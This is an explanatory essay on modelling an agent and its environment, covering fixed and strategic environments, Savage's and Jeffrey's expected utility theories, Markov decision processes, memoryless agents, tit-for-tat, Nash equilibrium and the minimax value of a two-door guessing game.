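# Modelling an agent and its environment together: fixed environments, strategic environments and the choices they call for

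## How an agent and an environment are represented together

Decision theory studies how someone should choose when the result depends partly on things outside their control. Game theory studies the case in which some of those things are other agents making their own choices. Both theories divide a situation into an agent, who has options, and an environment, which is everything else that affects the outcome. In both, the agent's choice and the environment together determine the outcome, but the theories differ in how the environment can behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's mass, its grip on the ground and the slope below it don't depend on what the kicker has in mind. The person may see the kick coming and step aside or hit back, and will decide partly by guessing what the kicker would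 do next. Rational choice and learning about the environment therefore work differently in the two cases, although the same notation can represent both.

### The outcome table

At its simplest the notation is a table. Rows stand for the agent's options, columns for the ways the environment might be, and each cell holds the outcome that follows when that row meets that column. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, build a whole theory on such tables. They define one by a set of acts, a set of environment states, and a function that takes one of each and returns a possible world. In one of their examples a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway without knowing the weather:

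| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much the driver likes each outcome. If she can put a probability on each column, the expected utility of a row is the average of its cells, weighted by those probabilities. According to expected utility theory, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, she should choose the row with the highest expected utility. The highway is worth 5 in any weather. The seaside road has an expected utility of 5, plus twice the probability of sun, minus four times the probability of rain, so she should take it exactly when sun is more than twice as likely as rain.

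Most of what follows uses a smaller table, for a game in which a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors. The agent guesses a door and earns nothing if the guess is wrong. The game is adapted from Ortega and Legg's *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018), which uses a slot machine with two arms, only one of which pays out in any round.

| | Prize behind door 1 | Prize behind door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess door 1 | 1 | 0 |
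| Guess door 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent guesses door 2 with probability q and the prize is behind door 2 with probability r. If the guess and the placement are independent, the agent's expected utility is qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

Neither table shows where its columns come from. A column is a passive state of nature in a plain decision problem but another agent's option in a game, where each cell also needs a second number for what the outcome is worth to that agent. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes, thinks games need no special concept of rationality. In his view, the person choosing can treat other people's acts as facts about an uncertain world, on a par with chance events and natural disasters. This seems right about the table, but the difficulty is in how the agent arrives at r. The driver's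 odds of rain do not change when she decides what to do, whereas the odds that an opponent picks a given column may well change with the agent's decision.

### Policies and environments as rules

Most interactions involve more than one choice, so a single row or column is not enough to represent each side. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts from two finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, each with at least two members. A history is the record of actions and observations exchanged so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every history. An environment is a rule that gives a probability distribution over observations for every history that ends in an action. Each action and the observation that follows it are added to the history, which is then the policy's next input. Rewards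 represent the agent's goal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) pairs every observation with a numerical reward and defines the agent's problem as choosing a policy that maximizes expected reward.

A policy in this sense is an abstract function. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes it from the program that implements it, and two programs that work quite differently internally can implement the same policy. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) points out that an agent needs an action even for histories that would never occur. For example, a policy that always chooses door 1 first still specifies what to do after choosing door 2 first. In many environments, these extra instructions are only a formality.

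When a policy interacts with an environment, the two generate a single stream of actions and observations, called the joint process. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) treats modelling the environment, the agent and the joint process as three prediction problems. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, a model of the agent predicts actions from observations, and a model of the joint process predicts the stream that this particular pair produces. Unlike the joint model, the environment and agent models also have to cover hypothetical cases that the pair never reaches.

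The probability of any history in the joint process is the product of a factor from the agent and a factor from the environment. Suppose the agent plays the two-door game twice, guessing door 2 with probability 0.7 each time, and the prize is behind door 2 with probability 0.6 each time. For the history in which the agent guesses door 2 both times, winning first and then losing, the agent's factor is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the environment's factor is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The history therefore has probability 0.49 × 0.24, or about 0.12.

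The two rules are symmetric. Abel and colleagues note that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. In the outcome table, the same swap exchanges rows and columns, which Garrabrant and colleagues call taking the dual. Ortega and Legg arrive at the symmetry by asking how one should play as the slot machine. To the machine, a competent player is an environment that seems to anticipate where the payout will be. That player looks friendly if the machine aims to pay out and hostile if it aims to keep the money.

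A rule from histories to symbols has the same form whether it describes a chess master or a thermostat, so a modeller can treat things without aims as players. In *Basic Decision Theory*, a chapter on planning for robots, LaValle (2020) represents every kind of uncertainty as the move of a second decision maker called nature. He adds that nature is usually a fiction that pursues no benefit of its own. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) had already compared criteria for playing against such an opponent.

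A whole interaction can also be put back into one table, with a row for every policy and a column for every environment. The number of rows grows quickly with the number of rounds. In two rounds of the two-door game, if the agent learns after each guess whether it won, a deterministic policy needs a first guess and a second guess for each of the four possible records of round one. That makes five choices between two doors, so there are 32 policies. With three rounds there are 2,097,152.

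But many of these rows are identical. A policy that starts with door 1 never reaches a history that starts with door 2, so its instructions for those histories don't affect any cell, and there are only 8 distinct rows among the 32. Garrabrant and colleagues merge identical rows, reasoning that two acts with the same outcome in every column are the same act to the agent. Merging is harmless as long as every column is a rule from histories to observations.

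### Four kinds of environment

Some environments are unaffected by the agent's actions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives the example of weather prediction, where the forecaster's guesses have no effect on the rain. In the two-door game, suppose the placement probabilities are fixed at 0.4 for door 1 and 0.6 for door 2. The agent's expected utility is then 0.4 + 0.2q, which reaches its maximum of 0.6 when the agent always guesses door 2. Guessing each door with its placement probability would give only 0.52.

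Other environments react to what the agent does, by a rule that stays the same whoever is playing. Suppose the game repeats, and the prize always goes behind the door the agent did not guess in the previous round. An agent that sticks with one door wins nothing after the first round, and might conclude that an opponent is working against it. An agent that switches every time wins every round after the first. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) represents a reactive environment as a tree, with observations on the nodes and actions on the branches. The tree is fixed in advance, and the agent's actions decide which path it takes through it.

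Both of these are fixed environments, because their rule does not depend on the agent's policy. A fixed rule can still react to every action the agent takes. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), the adversary prepares the entire sequence of loss functions (the rules that set the player's penalty in each round) before play begins, yet each function takes as input every action the player has taken so far, including the current one. But a fixed rule cannot vary with what the agent would have done in other situations. After a given history and action, the probability of each next observation is the same for every policy that could have led there. The agent's problem is therefore one of optimisation, since the rule stays the same while the agent looks for the best policy.

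In a strategic environment, someone with aims picks the environment's rule in anticipation of the agent's policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller choosing among three bridges: a safe one, one where falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross, and one where cobras kill 20%. The bridges are easy to rank until the example makes the traveller a fugitive and puts a pursuer with a gun on the far bank. The pursuer can work out any reason the fugitive has for choosing a bridge, and she will think first of waiting at the safe one.

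In the two-door game, the pursuer's counterpart is a hostile placer, who wants the guess to fail and hides the prize at the same time as the agent guesses. If the agent guesses door 2 more often, a placer who works this out will hide the prize behind door 1. If the agent guesses each door half the time, it earns 0.5 wherever the prize is, because the formula gives 0.5 for every r when q = 0.5. The placer can hold the agent to 0.5 by hiding the prize behind each door half the time. When both do this, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that moves count as simultaneous if each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, so the placer may have hidden the prize last week.

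Once the placer has chosen r, the agent faces ordinary odds again. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* accordingly treats adversarial environments as special cases of its general history-based rule. An environment is strategic if its rule would have been different had the agent been expected to follow a different policy, and the rule alone doesn't show this.

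In the remaining kind the environment takes shape after the agent's policy is known or predicted. A great deal then hangs on how far the prediction reaches. The table gives the most the agent can earn at the two doors:

| What the placer knows | Hostile placer | Friendly placer |
|---|---|---|
| Only what reasoning about the agent suggests | 0.5 | 1, if both settle on the same door |
| The agent's probabilities, but not the guess | 0.5 | 1 |
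| The actual guess | 0 | 1 |

A hostile placer who knows the agent's probabilities puts the prize behind the door the agent is less likely to choose, so the agent earns the smaller of q and 1 − q and does best by flipping a fair coin. If the hostile placer foresees the guess itself, flipping a coin doesn't help. The formula for expected utility fails in this case because the guess and the placement are no longer independent. A friendly placer with either kind of knowledge rewards the agent for being predictable.

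In the bottom row of that table, a hostile placer who always foresees the guess produces the same payoffs as a machine that waits for the guess and then moves the prize to the other door, and that machine is a fixed environment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the chooser to do. If the predictor forecasts the act itself with a set accuracy, and the chooser cannot randomise unpredictably, an ordinary Markov decision process (the standard model of a fixed environment) can represent the problem. It can no longer do so when the environment depends on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its act.

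Such dependence can also arise from the behaviour of many people, none of whom needs to be a brilliant predictor. Bell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers cannot tell which style it has picked, so a trial may well favour careful driving. If carmakers then sell thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. The same careful action now has worse results than in the trial because the policy behind it has changed. Bell and colleagues do not model every such case as a game, because this can happen even if the other drivers are not responding rationally. The wider term "policy-dependent environment" covers anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's whole policy.

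An agent's whole policy includes instructions for histories that never occur. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) prove that these instructions alone can determine an agent's reward. Their environment simulates the agent before play starts and gives the simulation a made-up history in which the agent has opened with action b. If the simulated agent then takes action a, the real agent gets an initial reward of 1. Otherwise it gets 0, and all later rewards are 0 in both cases. Consider one agent that always takes a, and another that always takes a except after that made-up history, where it takes b. Neither ever opens with b, so they behave identically in every situation they can reach, but the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. No fixed environment could distinguish them, so their rows in the large table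 of policies against environments are identical until this environment is added as a column.

Alexander and colleagues argue that a fixed environment might not produce the same effect by letting the agent go down one path, rewinding, and sending it down another. The agent would remember the first path, and that memory might change how it acts on the second.

They also tested four standard learning algorithms in an environment of this sort. On a quarter of turns there is a button, and the agent earns 1 for pressing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns there is no button and the agent's action makes no difference. It loses 1 if it would have pressed a button had there been one, and gains 1 if it would not. Pressing every button averages −0.5 a turn, and never pressing averages +0.5. Over 100,000 steps, three of the algorithms averaged between −0.45 and −0.50, close to the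 score for pressing every time, and the best, PPO, averaged −0.24. Each press earned a reward on the turn when it happened, and nothing in the agents' observations showed that their losses on other turns came from their readiness to press.

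## Choosing when the environment is fixed

In a fixed environment, a rational agent chooses a policy with the highest expected utility. But agents rarely know exactly which environment they are in. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known treatment of that uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

### Acts, states and outcomes

Savage describes a decision in terms of outcomes, states and acts. Outcomes are whatever the agent cares about, states are the ways the world might be in respects the agent cannot control, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act f as the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(f(s)), where P(s) is the probability of s and u(f(s)) is the utility of the outcome that f assigns to s. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences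 among acts satisfy his axioms chooses as if maximising this sum, and that these preferences determine P uniquely.

Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* applies the formula to the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet has a utility of −10, carrying the umbrella on a dry day −1, and the other two outcomes 0. If the probability of rain is 0.3, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −0.7 and leaving it −3. The same 0.3 appears in both sums because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather. Savage's assumption that acts do not affect which state holds lets the agent estimate the chance of rain once and use that estimate for every option, including any suggested later.

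Without the assumption, some very natural reasoning goes wrong. Titelbaum borrows a case from the philosopher Paul Weirich, in which a student wonders whether to study for an exam:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 18 | −5 |
| Don't study | 20 | −3 |

Studying takes effort, so not studying is better by 2 in each column. An act dominates another if it does better in every state, and Savage's theory always recommends a dominant act. The student concludes that studying is pointless, forgetting that studying changes the odds of being in the left-hand column. Savage would reject the table because he requires the states to be independent of the acts.

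One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, also depends on that requirement. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, an agent following the principle ignores those states when comparing the acts. But if one of the acts makes those states more likely, the agent has good reason to prefer it when the shared outcome is wonderful and to avoid it when the shared outcome is dreadful.

### Redescribing the states

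The student's table needs different states as its columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same change for a smoker who is thinking of quitting. It uses the way the smoker's body would react to smoking as the state, rather than length of life, because smoking shortens life. Karni (2017) gives a general method in *States of nature and the nature of states*, which is to list the available actions and possible outcomes and define a state as a function from actions to outcomes. The student has two actions and two possible outcomes, so there are four states.

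| | Passes either way | Passes only by studying | Passes only by not studying | Fails either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 18 | 18 | −5 | −5 |
| Don't study | 20 | −3 | 20 | −3 |

Now neither row dominates. Let p be the probability of the second column and h the probability of the third, in which the student perhaps stays up too late revising. Studying gains 21 in the second column, loses 25 in the third and loses 2 in the others, so it is better when p − h is greater than 2/23, or about 0.09.

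A state of this kind is a rule for responding to the agent's actions, which makes it a deterministic environment that lasts for one step. Savage's requirement then amounts to the definition of a fixed environment. The student's choice can affect the exam result to any degree, as long as it doesn't affect how the result *would* depend on studying.

With m outcomes and n actions, the recipe produces m to the power n states, so three actions with three outcomes give 27 states, and ten actions with three outcomes give 59,049. Savage's theorem also requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, and three actions with three outcomes give more than 7.6 trillion such functions.

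Many of these acts are impossible to perform. Karni discusses a man whose wife may or may not have surgery, and may live or die. There are four states and 16 acts, but only two of the acts are open to the couple. Another act has the wife living in every state, including the one in which she dies with or without surgery. When the game theorist Robert Aumann pressed Savage on a similar case in 1971, Savage answered that he could contemplate the lady dying medically and yet being restored to her husband in good health. Karni finds it far-fetched that people reason this way, and interprets the act as an imaginary treatment that would save her where existing ones fail. Even so, nobody could settle a bet on what surgery would have done for a patient who received the imaginary treatment instead.

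The couple also can't find out which of the four states was the true one, because they will see only what happens under the option they take. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020), in *States and Contingencies*, warn that states detailed enough to resolve all uncertainty can undermine the idea that preferences are observable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's project is also close to circular, because he wants to infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences, but to set up the table he must already know which features of the world she believes to be independent of her acts.

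These objections seem serious for Savage's attempt to derive probabilities from preferences. They matter much less to an agent who already has probabilities and only wants to choose well. The student can work out the two rows that correspond to real options and ignore the others.

### Letting acts bear on the probabilities

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey preferred to leave the states as the agent naturally describes them and change the formula. He replaces P(s) with P(s | A), the probability of the state given that the agent performs act A. Titelbaum retells Jeffrey's example of a dinner guest choosing a wine. White wine is worth 1 to the guest with chicken and −1 with beef, while red is worth 0 with chicken and 1 with beef. If the guest thinks the host will choose the meat to suit the wine with probability 0.75, whichever wine the guest chooses, white has an expected utility of 0.5 and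 red 0.75. If instead the menu is already settled and the guest is 75% sure of chicken, white is still worth 0.5, but red falls to 0.25. In this case the acts and states are independent, so Jeffrey's formula gives the same results as Savage's.

Jeffrey's formula also handles the original exam table. Studying comes out better when it raises the probability of passing by more than 2/23, the same threshold that the four-column table gave. The two methods agree because p − h is the amount by which studying raises that probability.

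They can disagree when an act is evidence about the state without influencing it. Titelbaum imagines a drinker who believes that ordering a third cocktail is a sign of an addictive personality, and that people with such personalities tend to become smokers. The drink adds 1 to the drinker's utility, and becoming a smoker subtracts 100. Under Jeffrey's formula, the drinker should abstain if ordering the drink raises the probability of becoming a smoker by more than 0.01, even though the drink would not change the drinker's personality. Critics of Jeffrey find this absurd, and much of the argument concerns Newcomb's problem, which a later section covers.

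A drawback of Jeffrey's approach is that the preferences his axioms allow do not generally fix a single probability function. Two functions that fit the same preferences may even differ on which of two propositions is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored the theory.

Another solution, from the economist Jacques Drèze, is to let the agent influence the events it bets on. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, considers an archer at the Olympics who would be equally happy to stake $100 on winning, on losing or on a coin toss. With $100,000 at stake, the archer might no longer be indifferent, because a prize that large for losing is a reason to miss the target. In Drèze's model, the agent chooses a bet and an unobserved strategy at the same time, and each strategy gives the events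 a different probability distribution. The agent values a bet at the highest expected utility it has under any attainable distribution.

*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives an example that shows how far this departs from Savage's framework. A manager can advise a colleague on whether to promote someone, and her advice can move the probability of promotion anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount. A bet that pays $100 if the promotion happens is worth $75 to her, and so is a bet that pays $100 if it does not. If she used a single probability of promotion for both bets, the two values would add up to $100.

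Suppose a coin decides which of the two bets she holds. If she sees the coin land before advising her colleague, she can give the advice that favours her bet and expect $75. If the coin lands after the promotion is settled, she can expect only $50 whatever she does. An agent with no influence over the event would not care about the order, and Savage's followers Anscombe and Aumann made this indifference an axiom. Drèze weakens the axiom so that the agent may prefer to see the coin early but never prefers to see it late. He thinks this assumption is implausible for games of strategy.

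Baccelli proves that this manager's choices look just like those of someone who has no influence at all, but who entertains several probability distributions and always counts on the most favourable one. An observer who sees only her bets would therefore learn rather little about her. Baccelli also uses the result to answer the claim, which he quotes from the philosopher James Joyce, that Savage's framework makes sense only when acts do not change the probabilities of states. Drèze's rule still evaluates functions from states to outcomes, but it gives up the single probability function and, with it, the sure-thing principle.

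### Choice over time

When an agent acts repeatedly, its early actions change the situations it faces later. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for each move. A state here is the agent's current situation, such as a position on a board, and the agent's actions change it, unlike a state in Savage's theory, which covers everything the agent cannot control and never changes. The process has the Markov property, meaning that once the current state and action are known, earlier ones don't help predict what comes next.

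Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward after one step by γ, after two steps by γ², and so on. Albrecht and colleagues note that 1 − γ can also stand for the chance that the process ends after any given step. The best total that the agent can expect from state s, written V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over the possible next states s′.

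Their example is a Mars rover that has to get back to base, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. It can go straight down a steep slope, with an even chance of arriving (+10) or being destroyed (−10), so the slope is worth 0. The other route passes two sites. The rover is certain to reach base from the second site, which makes that site worth 10. From the first site, it reaches the second with probability 0.8, for a reward of −1, and otherwise gets stuck, for a reward of −3. The first site is therefore worth 0.8 × (−1 + 0.95 × 10) − 0.2 × 3 = 6.2. From the start, the rover reaches the first site with probability 0.9, with the same rewards for moving and getting stuck, so this route is worth 0.9 × (−1 + 0.95 × 6.2) − 0.1 × 3, or about 4.1. This is more than the slope is worth, so the rover should take the route past the two sites.

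With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Putting any guess at the values into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new ones differ by at most γd. Repeating the step therefore makes every starting guess converge to the same values, which are the equation's only solution. An action's worth in a state is then its expected reward plus the discounted value of where it leads, and the agent can take the action that is worth most. Choosing randomly between actions gives an average of their worths, which can't exceed the largest. Remembering the past doesn't help either, because two histories that end in the same state leave the agent with the same prospects.

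### An agent without memory

This argument assumes the agent can see what state it is in. In the version of the two-door game where the prize always goes behind the door the agent did not guess last time, the state is the agent's previous guess. Suppose the agent cannot remember that guess and learns nothing about its winnings until the game is over. Its only deterministic policies are to guess door 1 every time or door 2 every time, and both win nothing after the first round. If it instead guesses door 2 with probability q in each round, it wins whenever two successive guesses differ, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). This is highest when q = 1/2, so the best the agent can do is toss a fair coin each round and win half the time.

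The forum post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* describes the same game with rewards of R and −R. Always choosing the same action loses R on every turn except perhaps the first, and choosing by a fair coin flip breaks even on average. An agent with memory can do better by alternating, which earns R on every turn after at most one loss.

The earlier argument against coin tosses fails here because q appears in the formula twice. It determines both what the agent guesses now and which state the agent is likely to be in when it guesses. With full observation, the agent can choose an action separately for each state, so a single probability no longer has to determine both.

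A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is one with incomplete observation. For this sort of reason, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) included random policies in their search for good policies in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that every POMDP of the kind it studies has an optimal memoryless policy that randomises only to a limited degree.

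An agent that remembers everything does not need to choose actions at random. It can keep track of its belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history so far, and treat that belief as its state. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes the result as an ordinary Markov decision process with infinitely many states, all visible to the agent. According to the same survey, no algorithm can find an optimal policy for every POMDP. Giving up memory makes the search finite in some cases, but finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method always works. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) repeats that hardness result and lists several settings in which random memoryless policies did better than deterministic ones.

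### Several possible environments

Often the agent knows only that the environment follows one of several rules. If the agent can assign each rule a probability, it can average them into a single fixed environment.

Suppose one of two placers hides the prize in every round of the two-door game. One puts it behind door 2 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. The agent thinks them equally likely and sees where the prize was after each guess. In the first round, the probability that the prize is behind door 2 is 0.55. If it is there, the agent thinks the first placer more likely, and the probability for the next round rises to about 0.77. If it is behind door 1, the probability falls to about 0.28. In the averaged environment, the probabilities therefore depend on earlier rounds, although neither placer's do. Over two rounds, the agent's best policy is to guess door 2 first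 and then whichever door had the prize, which wins 1.3 prizes on average.

In general, each candidate's weight after a history is its initial probability times the probability it gave to the observations in that history, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The agent's action probabilities don't appear because they would multiply every weight by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. The factor is the same because the policy depends only on the history, not on which candidate is true. The averaged probability of the next observation therefore depends only on the history and the latest action, not on the policy that chose the actions, which is what it means for an environment to be fixed.

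A policy's expected reward in the averaged environment is the average of its expected rewards in the candidate environments, weighted by their initial probabilities. Finding the best policy under uncertainty is therefore the same problem as finding the best policy for one known environment, though the need for memory makes it harder to solve. An agent that has a list of candidates but no probabilities for them needs a different criterion.

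### Playing against tit-for-tat

The other party in a fixed environment can be a player in a game, provided that it follows a set rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting dominates if they play once. Now suppose they play indefinitely and the other player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for programs playing this game, and tit-for-tat won both.

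To the agent, tit-for-tat is a Markov decision process with two states, one in which it is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. The agent's last move determines the state. Some deterministic policy that looks only at the state must be optimal, and there are just four of those. Two of them cooperate whenever tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, and since the game begins in that state they produce the same play. So only three streams of payoffs need comparing:

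- Constant cooperation earns 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ).
- Constant defection earns 5 and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ).
- Alternation, starting with a defection, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − γ²).

Multiplying the first two totals by 1 − γ shows that cooperation does at least as well as constant defection when 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, which means γ is at least 1/2. Because 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), cooperation does at least as well as alternation when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, which means γ is at least 2/3. Constant cooperation is therefore optimal exactly when the discount factor is 2/3 or more.

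Someone who compared cooperation only with constant defection would wrongly conclude that cooperation is best for γ between 1/2 and 2/3. At γ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and constant defection 6.5, but alternating between defection and cooperation is worth about 7.8. An agent that alternates gets 5 when it defects, then gets 0 in the next round, when it cooperates so that tit-for-tat will cooperate again. Constant defection is best only when γ is below 1/4, because the next 5 is then discounted too heavily to justify the round of 0.

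The agent in this calculation needs neither goodwill nor a theory of the other player's motives. Over many rounds, the agent's move affects which column it faces next, so the argument that defection dominates fails for the same reason as the student's argument. If the other player had adopted tit-for-tat because of what it expected the agent to do, the agent would calculate its best response in the same way, but it would also have to ask what would make the other player adopt a different rule.

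### Options, information and randomising

Three facts hold for any agent that maximises expected utility in a fixed environment. Their proofs are short, and all rely on the environment's rule staying the same when the agent gains an option, learns something or tosses a coin. Each fact can fail in a strategic environment.

**Extra options never hurt.** A new option adds a row to the table without changing the old rows or the column probabilities. The best old row is still available, so the maximum cannot fall. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, the driver discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. She will no longer take the highway, which is worth 5, but she can still take the seaside road if sun is likely enough.

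People do sometimes seem worse off with more options. Winning nothing may feel worse to someone who turned down a guaranteed prize than to someone who was never offered one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in Savage's theory, the description of an outcome must include such a difference. Adding the option therefore changes the entries in the old rows, so the proof no longer applies.

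**Free information never hurts.** Suppose the agent will see a signal before it acts. It can still follow any policy it had before by ignoring the signal, and it can now also follow policies that depend on the signal. The second fact therefore follows from the first. Let U(a | x) be the expected utility of act a given signal x, and let a* be the best act without the signal. For each x, the largest U(a | x) is at least as great as U(a* | x), and averaging over signals preserves the inequality.

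Information has value only if it might change what the agent does. In the umbrella example, a perfect forecast raises expected utility from −0.7 to 0. A forecast that is right 90% of the time, whether or not it rains, raises it to −0.37. One that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, because the risk of a soaking after a "dry" forecast is still high enough that the agent should carry the umbrella anyway.

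Drèze had to assume a version of this fact because strategies do not appear in his formal system. Once we write them out as part of the agent's policy, his assumption follows from the same argument. The manager who sees the coin early could still advise her colleague exactly as she would have without seeing it. The proof requires that the signal is free and that getting it does not change what it is about.

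**Randomising is never needed.** If the agent chooses among several policies by lottery, its expected utility is the average of theirs, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. At least one of those policies does at least as well as the average, so the agent can simply adopt it. Randomising does no harm when the policies are tied for best.

The forgetful agent at the two doors does best by tossing a fair coin in every round, but this does not contradict the proof. Tossing the coin amounts to a lottery over all possible sequences of guesses, and one of those sequences, strict alternation, does better than the lottery does on average. So a better deterministic plan exists, but the agent cannot carry it out because alternating requires remembering its last guess.

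## Choosing when the environment is another chooser

In a fixed environment, the agent can work out the odds before choosing. Its best response to tit-for-tat stays best because tit-for-tat's rule doesn't change. But a hostile placer chooses where to hide the prize based on what it expects the agent to guess. If the agent expects the prize behind door 2 with probability 0.6, its best response is to guess door 2 every time. A placer who anticipates this will hide the prize behind door 1. The agent's best response is then to guess door 1, which gives the placer a reason to go back to door 2. The sequence never settles, even though each choice is a best response to the one before.

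Gmytrasiewicz (2002), in *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory*, quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson on how decision analysis and game theory handle other choosers. A decision analyst first predicts what the others will do and then solves the agent's own problem, whereas a game theorist solves everyone's problem together, like simultaneous equations in several unknowns.

### Nash equilibrium

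A solution to these equations is a pair of policies that neither side's best response would change. Mathematicians call such a point a fixed point. Write u(π, σ) for what the agent expects when it follows policy π and the other side follows σ, and v(π, σ) for what the other side expects. The pair (π\*, σ\*) is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, if

u(π\*, σ\*) ≥ u(π, σ\*) for every policy π, and v(π\*, σ\*) ≥ v(π\*, σ) for every policy σ.

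Each inequality alone describes an ordinary decision problem, in which one side optimises while the other's choice is fixed. Finding an equilibrium is harder because both inequalities must hold at once. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise.

The two-door game has only one equilibrium, the one already described, in which the agent and a hostile placer each use both doors equally often. If the agent guessed door 2 more than half the time, the placer would always use door 1, and the agent should then always guess door 1. Every other departure from even odds fails in a similar way.

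### The value of the two-door game

This doesn't yet explain why the agent should play its half of the equilibrium. It might seem that the agent should guess each door half the time only if it expects the placer to use each door half the time, and that the placer should do so only if she expects the same of the agent. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, remarks that this will sound plainly circular to many people.

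Zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses, offer a way out of the circle. The mathematician John von Neumann compared the real game with two imaginary versions of it, as Spohn (1982) recounts in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*.

In one version, the agent has to reveal q, its probability of guessing door 2, before a hostile placer hides the prize. The agent can secure 0.5 by tossing a fair coin to choose a door.

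In the other version, the placer must reveal r, her probability of using door 2, before the agent guesses. The agent then gets the larger of r and 1 − r, and the placer can limit this to 0.5 by choosing r = 1/2.

So in the real game the agent can guarantee itself at least 0.5 whatever the placer does, and the placer can hold the agent to at most 0.5. The value of the game is therefore 0.5, and neither guarantee requires guessing what the other side is thinking.

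If the players could not randomise, the agent could guarantee itself only 0 and the placer could guarantee only that the agent got no more than 1, so these guarantees would rule out no outcome. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that randomising closes this gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. Aumann and Drèze, in *When All is Said and Done, How Should You Play*, date modern game theory from this theorem. They think the subject has not advanced beyond it on the basic questions of how to play and what to expect. With a friendly placer, for example, "both use door 1" and "both use door 2" are equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other.

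### Why the agent has to randomise

Suppose the prize is worth 3 behind door 2 and 1 behind door 1. If a fair coin decided the placement, the agent should always guess door 2, which would earn 1.5 on average, against 0.5 for door 1. Against a hostile placer, guessing door 2 with probability q earns an average of 3q if the prize is there and 1 − q if it is behind door 1. The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at q = 1/4. The agent should therefore guess the more valuable door only a quarter of the time, which guarantees it an average of 0.75. The placer also puts the prize behind door 2 a quarter of the time, because that makes the agent's two guesses equally good.

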